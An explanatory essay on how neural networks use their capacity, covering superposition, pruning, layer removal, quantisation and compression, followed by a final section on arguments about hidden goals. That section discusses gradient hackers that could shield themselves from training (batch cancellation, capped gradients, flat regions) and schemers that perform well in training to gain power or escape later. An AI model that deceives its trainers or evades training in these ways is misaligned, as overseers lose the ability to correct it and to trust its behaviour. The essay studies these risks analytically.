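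### More features than neurons

Bits per weight measure how much information a network stores, but not how the network arranges it. In *superposition*, a network represents each feature, such as "this text is French", with a combination of neurons, and the combinations overlap. This lets a network with a thousand neurons represent more than a thousand features, which would be the limit if each feature had its own neuron.

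Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Treat their activities as coordinates on a sheet of paper, and let five features be five arrows of length 1 from the centre, 72° apart, like the points of a star. When a feature is present, the network adds its arrow to the activity. To read a feature back, a later layer measures how far the activity extends along that feature's arrow, which for a single active feature is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

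| Features present | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

In the first row, interference gives features 2 and 5 a score of 0.31 although they are absent. A ReLU unit that sets scores up to 0.31 to zero removes this interference and leaves only feature 1. The same threshold works in the second row, where it leaves features 1 and 2, although both scores are too high. It fails in the third row because the arrows for 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow in the direction of 2. The later layer therefore detects feature 2, which is absent, and neither of the features that are present. No other layer could do better, because a weak feature 2 alone would produce exactly the same activity.

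The arrangement therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each feature is usually absent. If each of the five features is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more appear together in about 0.1% of cases. If each is present 20% of the time, this happens in 26% of cases, and the arrangement fails for half of the possible pairs. The network would then do better to represent only two features, at right angles.

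More neurons make it much easier to fit in many arrows that barely overlap. In a space of d dimensions, one per neuron, the square of the overlap between two random arrows is 1/d on average, so with 1,000 neurons a typical overlap is only about 0.03. The number of arrows that fit with overlaps below a fixed small value grows exponentially with d, according to a 1984 theorem by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss.

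Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, connected this geometry with scaling laws, the regular fall in a language model's loss as the model grows. When superposition is weak in their toy model, the network represents only the most frequent features, without interference, and ignores the others. The loss then depends on how common the ignored features are, and it follows a power law only if their frequencies do. When superposition is strong, the network represents all the features, and the loss comes from interference between them. The average squared overlap is about 1/d, so doubling the width halves the loss for a wide range of feature frequencies. Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and the fall in loss matched the toy model.

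If they are right, a large language model has no idle dimensions. Every direction would carry parts of many features, and removing one neuron would damage all of them slightly. The model would be too narrow to avoid loss from interference, so that loss would not count as waste. But the same fall in loss could have other causes, as weak superposition shows. A crowded space can also be badly used. A network that gave one direction to sums about pencils and another to sums about chickens would be just as crowded as one that used both directions for something new.

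With superposition, a network also needs less width to represent features than to compute with them. The counting argument for file size sets a minimum number of weights for computation. Suppose a layer takes a million features as input and computes a million new ones, each present when a particular pair of the old ones is present. There are about 5 × 10^11 possible pairs, so specifying one takes about 39 bits, and specifying a million takes 39 million. At 3.6 bits per weight, the layer needs about 11 million weights, or a square matrix of roughly 3,300 by 3,300. The width needed to represent features grows only with the logarithm of their number, whereas the width needed to compute arbitrary combinations of them grows faster than the square root of that number. To compute with features, a network must also remove interference at every layer, because errors that pass the threshold in one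 layer become inputs to the next.

Overlapping arrows thus let a network represent many more features with the same neurons, but they don't increase the number of bits its weights can store. The network still has to use some of its weights to specify which inputs turn each feature on, and the bits this takes count towards the 2 to 4 that it can store per weight.

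## How much of a trained network can be removed or compressed

The most direct way to look for unused capacity is to take away part of a trained network and see what it can no longer do. Engineers do this routinely, because smaller networks are cheaper to run. They have four main methods:

| Method | What it takes away | What it trains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | The weights closest to zero | The remaining weights |
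| Layer removal | Whole layers | A small adapter, or all the remaining weights |
| Quantisation | Digits of precision in every weight | Usually nothing |
| Distillation | The entire network, in favour of a smaller one | The smaller network, which learns to imitate the original's outputs |

Retraining a network after part of it is removed can restore abilities that the removal destroyed. If the network recovers only after a lot of retraining, the removed part was in use, although a smaller network can evidently do the same task. The choice of test matters at least as much as retraining, because a network can keep its score on one task and completely lose its ability at another.

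### Deleting single weights

By 2018, engineers knew that they could delete more than 90% of the weights of some image classifiers without losing accuracy. But the resulting small networks usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate when trained from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found a way to train small networks without these drawbacks. They trained a network, deleted the fifth of its weights that were closest to zero, reset the others to their original random values, and trained again. They repeated this procedure many times. If a resulting small network learned as well as the full one, they called it a winning ticket.

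One of their networks had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. With 21% of its weights left, it reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, it was slightly more accurate than the full network, and with 3.6% left (fewer than 10,000 weights), it was about as accurate. Three convolutional networks for CIFAR10, with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights, stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights remained.

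The pruned network's accuracy depended on its starting values. When Frankle and Carbin gave the surviving weights of the digit network new random starting values, accuracy fell below the original network's once 21% of the weights were left. With the original starting values, this didn't happen until 2.9% were left.

These networks had far more weights than their tasks required, and training had not put the surplus to use, contrary to the second half of premise 4. But deleting 96% of the weights removes less than 96% of the information, because rebuilding the pruned digit network also requires knowing which 3.6% of the positions to keep. Listing those positions takes about 60,000 bits, or 6 bits per surviving weight, which is more than the 2 to 4 bits that a weight can typically store.

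### Deleting whole layers

Each layer of a language model computes something from a shared running total, the residual stream, and adds the result to it. If a layer adds little, the later layers would receive almost the same input without it, so deleting it should do little harm.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. To delete a given number of layers, they found the block of that length whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, cut it out and joined the ends. They then "healed" the model by training an adapter on at most 328 million tokens of web text, whereas such models are typically pretrained on trillions.

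As Gromov and colleagues deleted more layers, accuracy on MMLU, an exam with four options per question, stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The fall came after they had deleted about half of the layers in the Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. A much cruder method, which deleted the deepest layers except the last, did badly at first but nearly matched their main method after healing, a small amount of fine-tuning. They take this as strong evidence that healing repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge.

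Other measures worsened as soon as layers were removed. After healing, the loss on web text rose steadily with the share of layers removed, without a jump at the point where the MMLU exam score collapsed. Any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. HellaSwag is also multiple-choice, so the format alone doesn't explain why MMLU scores held steady before the collapse.

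Pruning can do a good deal of damage to a model without changing its multiple-choice score. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and each of the three others 0.1. If pruning changes these to 0.4 and 0.2, the model still picks the right option, but the right answer takes 0.8 bits more to encode. The score changes only when another option becomes more probable than the right one.

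### Arithmetic and brackets fail first

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested more thoroughly whether retraining can restore the performance lost when layers are removed. They deleted a quarter of the layers from each of several models with 2 to 8 billion weights, then retrained each pruned model on answers written by the original model. This worked much better than retraining on ready-made answers. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks that required writing a solution, a program or a summary.

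To give the pruned models the best possible chance on GSM8K, they also retrained all the remaining weights on its training problems. Llama scored 79.3% before pruning, 0.9% after pruning, and 51.5% after retraining. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 89.4% to 2.1%, then recovered to 65.2%. Mistral 7B scored 46.1% before pruning and only 11.3% after retraining.

To find out what had broken, they deleted one layer at a time. Summaries hardly suffered unless deleting the layer damaged the model's writing in general. Deleting certain layers sharply lowered maths and programming scores, often while the text remained fluent. One test required only the first token of the answer to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6. Llama failed many of these when layers near its middle were deleted, so it had lost some of its ability to calculate, not just to write out a long solution. In Qwen, deleting layer 23 led to many programs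 with unbalanced brackets.

When Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature components from a language model, arithmetic was also among the abilities that suffered. Both results suggest that a model's calculations depend on many parts working together precisely, so a test of general knowledge is a poor way to tell whether those parts are unnecessary.

Much longer retraining may not be enough either. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth is a public model made by removing half the layers of a larger model and then distilling on about 94 billion tokens. After Shrestha and colleagues retrained it the same way as their own models, it scored 23.9% on GSM8K, which is 49% of the score of the unpruned model they compared it with. On a programming test, it kept 34% of that model's score. They treat this only as suggestive, because its developers chose the layers and training data differently, and they don't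 claim that full recovery is impossible.

Pruning can also change how a model reaches its answers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) tests whether the words that supposedly explain a model's answer really influence it, partly by measuring how much the model's confidence drops without those words. For Llama 2 on a set of film reviews, the drop grew from 0.108 to 0.200 with one attention layer removed and shrank to about zero with twelve removed. Such changes did not always coincide with a loss of accuracy.

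### Layers that refine the same prediction

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied why a model can lose so many deep layers and still pass an exam. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on maths problems, temporarily skipped one layer at a time and recorded what changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the computations of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on later layers or on the prediction of later tokens, but it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. The layers in the second half therefore seem to adjust the probabilities of the next token more or less independently of one another.

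Csordás and colleagues found no sign that models use more layers for harder problems, as one would expect if they solved problems in stages. They tested maths problems of increasing difficulty and questions that require several facts in a row. They also predicted the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one. This is weaker evidence, because the match was imperfect and the unexplained part could include computations the smaller model lacks.

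*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same underuse in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It acknowledges that the field needs better-validated measures of how much depth a model uses.

One likely cause is that the running total grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if each layer adds a vector of length 1 in a random direction, the total after L layers has a length of about √L. After 100 layers the length is about 10, so the next layer can change the total's direction only slightly unless its output is about ten times as long as the first layer's. Training could compensate by enlarging the later layers' weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this.

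Sun and colleagues (2025) called this problem the "curse of depth". *IMU-1* (2026) describes their remedy, which is to divide the normalised input of layer l by √l. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared models of 12 to 32 layers, trained with everything else the same, and found that the layers of the deeper models were less useful and more redundant. The remedy's effect is less certain. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not make models use their later layers more, although starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did.

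The deep layers still do something, however, since skipping one changes the prediction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, and suggests that similar layers reduce the error by averaging. If several people independently guess the weight of an ox, the average of their guesses has a smaller error than a typical single guess, and doubling the number of people halves the expected squared error. Each guess helps a little, but none builds on the others. A network that averages in this way resembles the version of network A in which ten units each multiply by 0.2. Deleting any part does some damage, even though fewer, better-organised parts might do the same job.

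The best evidence that depth can go to waste comes from very deep networks. *LayerRoPE* (2026) reports that the standard design stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. A 512-layer network can compute exactly what a 256-layer one computes, because half of its layers could add zero to the residual stream, so its extra loss is avoidable. Retuning the size of the weight updates for every design and depth did not remove the general pattern. An alternative design that widens the residual stream had the lowest loss at every depth.

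Transformers don't always underuse their depth. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths alone, the models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was clearer in a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, and clearer still when the model was trained to predict only the answers, not the questions. A model of general text has to spread probability over many plausible next words, and this may take up its later layers.

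### Fewer digits per weight

Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it to one of a few levels, such as 16 for 4 bits. The simplest version involves no retraining, so it is a cleaner test of the finished network than layer removal.

*Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) reports that rounding a model's weights does more damage when the model has trained on more data. The damage depends roughly on the number of training tokens per weight, so larger models are damaged less for the same amount of data. With enough tokens per weight, further training makes the rounded model worse. For example, if another trillion tokens lowered a model's loss by 0.02 at full precision but increased the damage from rounding by 0.03, stopping earlier would give a better rounded model. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) cites a similar result from Ouyang and colleagues,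 who found that large or undertrained models tolerated low precision while fully trained ones got considerably worse.

The suggested explanation is that a model stores more information in its weights as it trains, so less of their precision is spare. If this is right, unused capacity shrinks during training, as expected if the text still contains something to learn. The explanation also fits the Pythia experiments of Urdshals and colleagues, in which models needed more rounding levels later in training. Gromov and colleagues similarly speculate that some of their smaller models had fewer layers to spare because they had trained on more data per weight.

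Longer training can make rounding more damaging even if the network has stored no more information. Simple rounding methods space their levels evenly across the range of a group of weights. If longer training makes one weight in the group ten times as large as before, the levels move much further apart and all the other weights lose precision. To tell whether the damage comes from this wider range or from added information, one would have to measure what the network has stored as well as what rounding does to it.

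Another approach is to round the weights throughout training, so that the network can adapt. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) treats such a network as equivalent to one with fewer weights at full precision. In its formula, fitted to models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion weights, each additional bit adds less to the effective number of weights than the one before, until more precision makes almost no difference.

Morris and colleagues found that a network filled to capacity stores only about 3.6 bits in each 16-bit weight. Rounding the weights to 4 bits could in principle preserve all of that information, but rounding to 2 bits could not. A model that still works after 4-bit rounding may therefore have been full, and only one that still works at well under 3.6 bits per weight must have had spare capacity.

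### Weights that matter only during training

Defenders of large networks respond that the weights removed by pruning were still needed during training. The difficulty of training small networks from scratch supports this, but they disagree about why the extra weights help.

Frankle and Carbin suggested that a larger network contains more subnetworks, so one of them is more likely to have lucky initial weights. They called this an untested conjecture, but others have often repeated it as fact. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, tested it with data generated by a network of four hidden units. They collected initial weights from which another four-unit network learned the task perfectly, added a fifth unit with random weights, and trained again. If a lucky subnetwork were enough, every run should have succeeded, but only about 65% did. The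 fifth unit interferes unless training also removes its influence.

The conjecture also overestimates how much extra width helps. A network with eight hidden units contains 70 sets of four. If each set had a 90% chance of failing, independently of the others, all 70 would fail less than once in a thousand runs. In the experiments, the failure rate fell far more slowly than this as the networks got wider.

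Martinelli and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the shape of the loss. Suppose a network with three hidden units is stuck at a poor local minimum, where every small change raises the loss. Replacing one unit with two copies that split its outgoing weight between them usually turns this minimum into a saddle of the kind that Zhang, Saxe and Latham described, because the copies can lower the loss by moving apart. In one example, a three-unit network stopped with a small error on the four-unit task. A four-unit network made by splitting one of that network's units slowed at about the same error, then learned the task.

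The extra unit in this example learned a function of its own. If the network is wider than the task requires, some units will instead be idle or duplicate others, and an engineer can remove or merge them. Pruning finds these redundant units, but it doesn't show that the network could have done without them earlier in training.

A rough comparison suggests that the extra capacity needed for training may account for only part of what pruning removes. According to a count cited by Martinelli and colleagues, regions with perfect solutions start to outnumber the saddles inherited from narrower networks when a network is about 1.5 times as wide as its task requires. If that width were enough for training, about a third of the units would be superfluous once training ended, but Frankle and Carbin could delete up to 98% of the weights. The comparison is rough because the count isn't a probability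 of success and nobody knows the smallest adequate network for CIFAR10.

Networks with extra units can still get stuck during training. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 10% to 30% of very small networks got stuck at points where two units had identical incoming weights. Almost all of these points disappeared when each unit could also add a constant to its input.

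### Newer models of the same size

The usual evidence for avoidable loss is that new small models match old large ones. The tests by Shrestha and colleagues include three complete models with 7 to 8 billion weights, all released between May and September 2024. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 46.1%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.3% and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 89.4%. A network of Mistral's size could evidently have done far better on these problems.

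The three models have similar designs, so most of the difference probably comes from their training data, which may have included different amounts of school mathematics. Some of the difference may also be specific to the test, if a developer trained on very similar problems. The result therefore doesn't show that Mistral used its weights badly given its training data. Better data can teach a model better methods without adding weights, but judging by Li's test of obscure facts, it does much less to increase the number of facts the weights hold.

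To isolate how well a network uses its weights, researchers have to keep the data the same and change the network or the training procedure. The experiments on depth come closest to this, and they find avoidable loss, most clearly at 512 layers. In distillation, a small network is trained on a large network's probabilities. If it learns more this way than from the same text alone, its weights could hold a better solution than ordinary training had found. But the probabilities contain information that the text doesn't, so this comparison changes the data as well as the training.

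### A network generated by a smaller network

A network can need all its weights and still have a very short description. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) took this idea from biology. The human genome is far too small to list the connections of the cortex one by one, so it must contain rules for making them. In their method, every unit of a network gets a binary label, and a much smaller "genomic" network reads the labels of two units and outputs the weight between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network on its task and training the small network to reproduce the large network's weights.

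For handwritten digits, the large network had about 600,000 weights and the genomic network about 2,000, a 322-fold compression. The generated network classified 94% of new digits correctly without further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network. On CIFAR10, the generated network reached 76% at 92-fold compression, compared with 89% for the fully trained one. On the video game BeamRider, the generated network played almost as well as the fully trained one at roughly 3,500-fold compression.

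In the image tests, compression tripled the error rate for digits and more than doubled it for CIFAR10, so the loss was larger than it may appear from these percentages. The results also do not show that ordinary training produces weights with such short descriptions, because the repeated compression steered the large network towards weights that the small one could generate.

Compression also changed what the networks learned. When Shuvaev and colleagues used the CIFAR10 network as a starting point for learning to read house numbers, the compressed version worked as well as the original. When they transferred only the first layer, the compressed version did better, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data instead of 4.8. A simulated cheetah trained in the ordinary way often moved forward by tumbling or sliding on its back, while cheetahs controlled by compressed networks ran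 normally and adapted faster to stronger gravity. But a network compressed on digits gave no advantage in learning to recognise clothing. These results support the idea behind premise 3, that compact solutions tend to be more general, but only when training includes a pressure to compress, which ordinary training lacks.

### How a short description guarantees generalisation

There is a mathematical reason to expect compressed networks to generalise. Choose one network before seeing any data. The chance that its error rate on n independent training examples is lower than its true error rate by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). There are at most 2^C networks with a description of C bits, so the chance that any of them is so misleading is at most 2^C times as large. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these networks satisfies

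true error − training error ≤ √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The training data may determine which network we pick, but we must fix the code that turns descriptions into networks beforehand.

At 16 bits per number, the 2,000 numbers of the genomic network for digits take 32,000 bits. With 60,000 training images, the formula limits the gap between training and test error to about 43 percentage points. If the training error is also near 6%, the test error should be at most about 49%, which is a weak guarantee but still better than the 90% error of guessing. For the 600,000 weights of the full network, the limit is above 700 points, which is meaningless because the gap cannot exceed 100. Even a limit of 50 points for the small Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 would require compressing it to about 36,000 bits, or a fiftieth of a bit per weight.

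Large language models are very different because they are trained on so much data. Morris and colleagues give figures of 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3. At 16 bits per weight, describing such a model takes 128 billion bits. If the tokens were independent, the share of next tokens that it predicts wrongly could be at most 5.4 percentage points higher on new text than in training. Rounding the weights to 4 bits would halve this limit to 2.7 points, provided that the rounded model still did well on the training text.

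Tokens in a text are not independent. A version of the theorem allows for this, but it covers only new continuations of passages in the training data, not entirely different documents.

For the small image classifiers, the guarantee is useful only if nearly all of the original description is unnecessary. The language model would get its 5.4 points even if it used every bit of every weight, because it has nearly 2,000 training tokens per weight. Such a theorem can therefore explain good generalisation whether a network wastes much of its capacity or none.

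## What the claim implies for arguments about hidden goals

Some AI safety researchers worry that a model could behave well throughout training while pursuing a goal that its developers never intended. The best-known arguments on the subject depend mainly on factors such as which changes gradient descent makes to the weights and which of two equally successful solutions it favours. Spare capacity also seems relevant, because machinery that doesn't help with the task might survive if most of the weights were idle, while one might expect training to remove it from a network with no room left.

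### What gradient descent removes

A *gradient hacker* is a hypothetical part of a network that has its own objective and manipulates the network's outputs so that training preserves or strengthens it. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that ordinary training would almost certainly destroy such a part. The author tried and failed to construct small gradient hackers by hand, but admits that the failure may only reflect a lack of creativity.

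Gradient descent calculates how much a tiny change in each weight would change the loss, then changes all the weights at once, each according to its own effect. A gradient hacker therefore can't exempt its own weights from updates, as long as they affect the loss. It can't protect them by lowering the loss at other times either, because an update doesn't take into account earlier or later reductions. Wiring a circuit so that any sizeable change to it would cause an enormous loss also wouldn't protect it. Gradient descent only measures the effect of tiny changes, so it would make the change anyway and then repair the damage.

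Suppose a hacker H makes another part of the network, X, produce wrong answers. A single step of gradient descent weakens H's internal workings, its inputs and its connections to X. The same step makes X less sensitive to H and reduces X's influence on the output.

Genetic algorithms, which try random variations and keep the ones that do better overall, are easier to exploit than gradient descent. If a variation improves X enough to lower the loss by 5 but also strengthens H, which raises the loss by 1, a genetic algorithm keeps the whole variation because the loss still falls by 4. Gradient descent adjusts the two parts separately, so it improves X and weakens H. This is what Conjecture means by saying that gradient descent "leaves no slack".

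Slack in this sense does not depend on how many weights a network needs. Toy network A has a loss of zero, so no change to its weights could lower the loss, yet nine tenths of its capacity is unused. Conversely, a network could be full of stored answers and still have slack if engineers had trained it with a genetic algorithm. Pruning experiments are therefore very weak evidence about whether Conjecture is right.

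Conjecture concedes that real training differs from the ideal in several ways:

- Engineers usually cap very large gradients, so a part with huge weights might change only slowly.
- They average gradients over a batch of examples, so a part could raise the loss on some examples and lower it on others in such a way that the changes to its own weights cancel out.
- Some networks contain steps that pass no gradient backwards.
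- In very flat or badly scaled regions of the loss, a part might last for an entire training run.

Engineers could look for most of these without understanding the network, for example by recording which gradients they keep capping. Cancellation within batches would be harder to detect. The argument also assumes that a model's outputs don't affect its future training data. In reinforcement learning they do, which gives a gradient hacker another way to influence its own training.

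### Parts that receive almost no gradient

The exception for flat regions matters because a simplicity prior predicts many degeneracies, and the gradient along them is zero. A ReLU unit that outputs zero on every training example also gets no gradient, whatever it would do on other inputs. Gradient descent removes what raises the training loss, which a part of the network that stays inactive during training doesn't do.

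People who have tried to design gradient hackers have also considered redundancy. If two copies of a circuit can each produce the same effect, changing one weight in one copy should make no difference, so neither copy should receive much gradient. One reply is a short proof. Let C(x, y) be the combined output when the copies produce x and y. If neither copy receives any gradient whenever the two agree, then changing both together doesn't change C either. C(x, x) is therefore the same for every x, so the copies don't influence the network as long as they agree.

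The proof rules out only protection that holds at every value of x, but a hidden part needs protection only at the values that come up in training. Suppose a later layer adds the two outputs and caps the sum at 1. If each copy outputs 1, small changes to either or both leave the capped sum at 1. The cap provides this protection, since a single copy with an output of 2 would be just as safe. But the weights that carry the capped sum onward still receive a gradient. If the signal raises the loss, gradient descent can cut it off there, as Conjecture would predict.

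Weight decay also shrinks idle parts of the network, since it reduces every weight a little at each step whether or not that weight affects the loss. With a typical learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, a weight that gets no gradient loses one part in 100,000 per step and shrinks to about 37% of its original size after 100,000 steps. In the modular addition experiments, weight decay removed the stored answers once the network had a rule that made them redundant.

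A goal that produces good behaviour is much harder to remove than an idle part of the network. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the word "schemer" for a model that does well in training as a way of gaining power later. Because the goal makes the model perform well, gradient descent has no tendency to weaken it. The goal could still change, however. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that a schemer would behave the same way during training whatever its final goal was. The weights that determine whether that goal is to make paperclips or staples could then drift.

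### When two goals earn the same reward

Carlsmith also writes about slack, but he means how far training tolerates performance below the maximum. He compares low slack to a financial firm that immediately fires anyone who falls behind. Even with no slack of this kind, training can't distinguish between goals that earn the same reward. If the only gold objects in training are coins, a model that seeks gold coins and one that seeks anything gold will do equally well.

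Hubinger (2022) emphasises in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that the outcome then depends on inductive bias. He considers whether training depends heavily on the path it takes, so that similar runs end in different models, or nearly always ends at the same simple solution. He leans slightly towards the latter, partly because Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling produce similar functions, though their comparison covered only small networks.

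If training favours simple solutions, it may favour schemers. On Carlsmith's account of Hubinger's argument, a model's complexity is the sum of the complexities of its world model, its planning method and its goal, and the candidate models differ only in their goals. The goal that developers intend may be complicated, but almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming, so training could select the simplest of these.

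Carlsmith gives two reasons why training might prefer a simple goal. The one he finds most compelling is that a simple goal takes up fewer weights, so the model can use the rest to earn more reward. This relies on the second half of premise 4, that training puts freed weights to use. The other reason is that training may favour simplicity independently of reward, which is close to premise 2.

He doubts that the saving in weights is large. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or a millionth of the model. A schemer would save even less, because it has to understand what its developers want to pretend to comply. It may differ from a model that isn't scheming only in which concept it uses as its goal. If it had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to specify one. At one weight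 per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of the model.

Carlsmith compares this small saving with the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do. If working out that it should perform well takes 10 of the 10,000 steps a network can carry out in sequence, that reasoning uses 0.1% of the computation, while a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights. He concludes that the reasoning probably uses more resources than the simpler goal saves. The estimate is rough, as he says, because a model might do this reasoning in parallel with other work or remember the conclusion. Nobody knows how many weights are equivalent to one step of computation, either.

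### A goal that costs 1,000 extra bits

Suppose the intended goal takes 1,000 more bits to specify than the simplest goal that would lead to scheming. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can store 28.8 billion bits. The extra 1,000 bits would take up about 278 weights, or 3.5 parts in 100 million of the model's capacity. Freeing these weights could hardly improve performance even in a full network, and would not help in a network that already had idle weights.

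Suppose instead that the prior probability of a goal falls as 2^(−K), where K is its complexity in bits. The intended goal is then 2^1000, or about 10^301, times less probable than the simpler one, even though its extra 1,000 bits take up a negligible share of the network's capacity.

For a Bayesian learner, a small difference in performance would cancel this penalty. Over 15 trillion training tokens, the intended goal would only have to improve predictions by an average of 0.00000000007 bits per token to make up for 1,000 bits. But if both goals produce exactly the same outputs on the training data, more data of the same kind will never reduce the penalty. People who worry about schemers have this situation in mind.

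We can't predict what training will do from either calculation. The share of capacity shows only that a shortage of weights is unlikely to determine which goal the network learns. The penalty of 2^(−1000) assumes that a network's prior depends on program length, but the bound on P(f) is only an upper limit. The penalty also assumes a Bayesian learner, which SGD is not.

Carlsmith points out another difficulty with relying on simplicity alone. If "maximise hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal, a strong enough preference for simplicity would produce models that want hydrogen even if nothing in their training concerned it. He finds this hard to believe. If goals that were prominent in training are simpler for a model to adopt, the intended goal is simpler to adopt too, because it was more prominent than most.

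### Counting the goals

Each complex goal may be less probable than a simple one, but there are far more complex goals, and the two effects can cancel, as they do for Boolean functions. Some people therefore argue from the number of possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) describes the general pattern: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X.

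The argument about schemers is that only a few goals make a model do well for the intended reasons, while a huge variety of goals could make it scheme. Carlsmith does not think comparing the numbers is enough. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he prefers it. Similarly, if there were 2^100 schemers for every other successful model, and each training step could at least halve the range of possible goals, 100 steps of selection would be enough to overcome the difference. Carlsmith relies on a vaguer version of the argument, which he calls unprincipled. Because there are many ways to end up with a schemer, he thinks the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it.

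Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. About 10^430,000,000 functions fit those examples, and nearly all of them get most other sums wrong, yet the network learned to answer new sums. Training can also find bad solutions. Other researchers rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, and produced networks that were almost perfect in training but no better than chance on new cases. Belrose and Pope blame the assumption that all the possibilities are equally likely.

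Commenters under the essay replied that one should count weight settings instead of functions, which favours simple functions and so predicts that networks will generalise. One commenter called the counting and simplicity arguments "two sides of the same coin". A program that contains only "the goal is" and reads the rest from whatever happens to be in memory is short, but it can end up with any of a vast number of goals. Such a program resembles the 20-bit machine with its spare bits. Another commenter asked what the counting adds once simplicity has determined the probabilities.

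The replies answer the parody better than they support the original argument. Using the corrected count requires knowing how much of the weight space schemers occupy, and nobody has measured that. On the other hand, testing a network on new sums can reveal the error the parody concerns, but it can't rule out schemers, which worry people because they would pass such tests.

Belrose and Pope also argue that the biases of real networks make scheming less likely. Networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little as the input changes, while a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a chance to escape. But a function that responds only to a rare cue can still have a very low average sensitivity. If it outputs 1 only when 20 particular bits are all 1, its average sensitivity is about 0.00004, compared with 1 for the function that returns the first bit. They add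 that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would make long chains of reasoning difficult. This matters less for models that can write out their reasoning step by step.

They also argue, more strongly, that a network learns many habits that apply in different situations, and that "goal" is only a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues found that models do arithmetic with heuristics, which shows that a capable model need not contain the single mechanism one would expect. If goals work the same way, no separate part of the network is a goal with a length of K bits, and we can't add up the complexity of a world model, a planner and a goal. But arithmetic is very different from long-term planning, so this is more a reason to be cautious about the sum than a refutation of it. Estimates of the risk of scheming still differ widely. Belrose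 and Pope put the chance that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, while Carlsmith puts it at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are somewhat more capable than people.

### A prior that is worse than ours

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has a different worry about inductive bias. He thinks a neural network's prior is worse than the beliefs a thoughtful person would start from, and that training may therefore produce something inside the network that uses a better prior.

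To illustrate this, he imagines a programming language in which every character has to appear ten times. A program of 1,000 characters then takes up 10,000. But if a programmer can write an interpreter for a more sensible language in 200 characters, the interpreter takes up 2,000 and the program can follow at its normal length, for a total of 3,000. A learner that prefers short programs would choose this version, and would in effect replace its own prior with a better one.

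Christiano suspects that the replacement could be an agent that reasons about the world. It could rule out most random programs from the start, for example because they describe worlds in which no such agent could exist. If the agent's better predictions save more bits than it takes to describe the agent, the learner will select it. But many goals give an agent a reason to predict well, and it might stop doing so on questions whose answers nobody can check. In that case the compact general algorithm of premise 3 would itself be the source of the hidden goal. Even without such a goal, the new prior might work well on questions with checkable answers and badly on others.

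Belrose and Pope object that such worries come from the theory of Solomonoff induction, which neural networks don't resemble. Carlsmith is also sceptical of arguments about unlimited searches through programs. Christiano himself is unsure how serious the problem is in practice, but he would prefer to give the network a better prior from the start, so that no agent inside it could gain an advantage by using its own prior.
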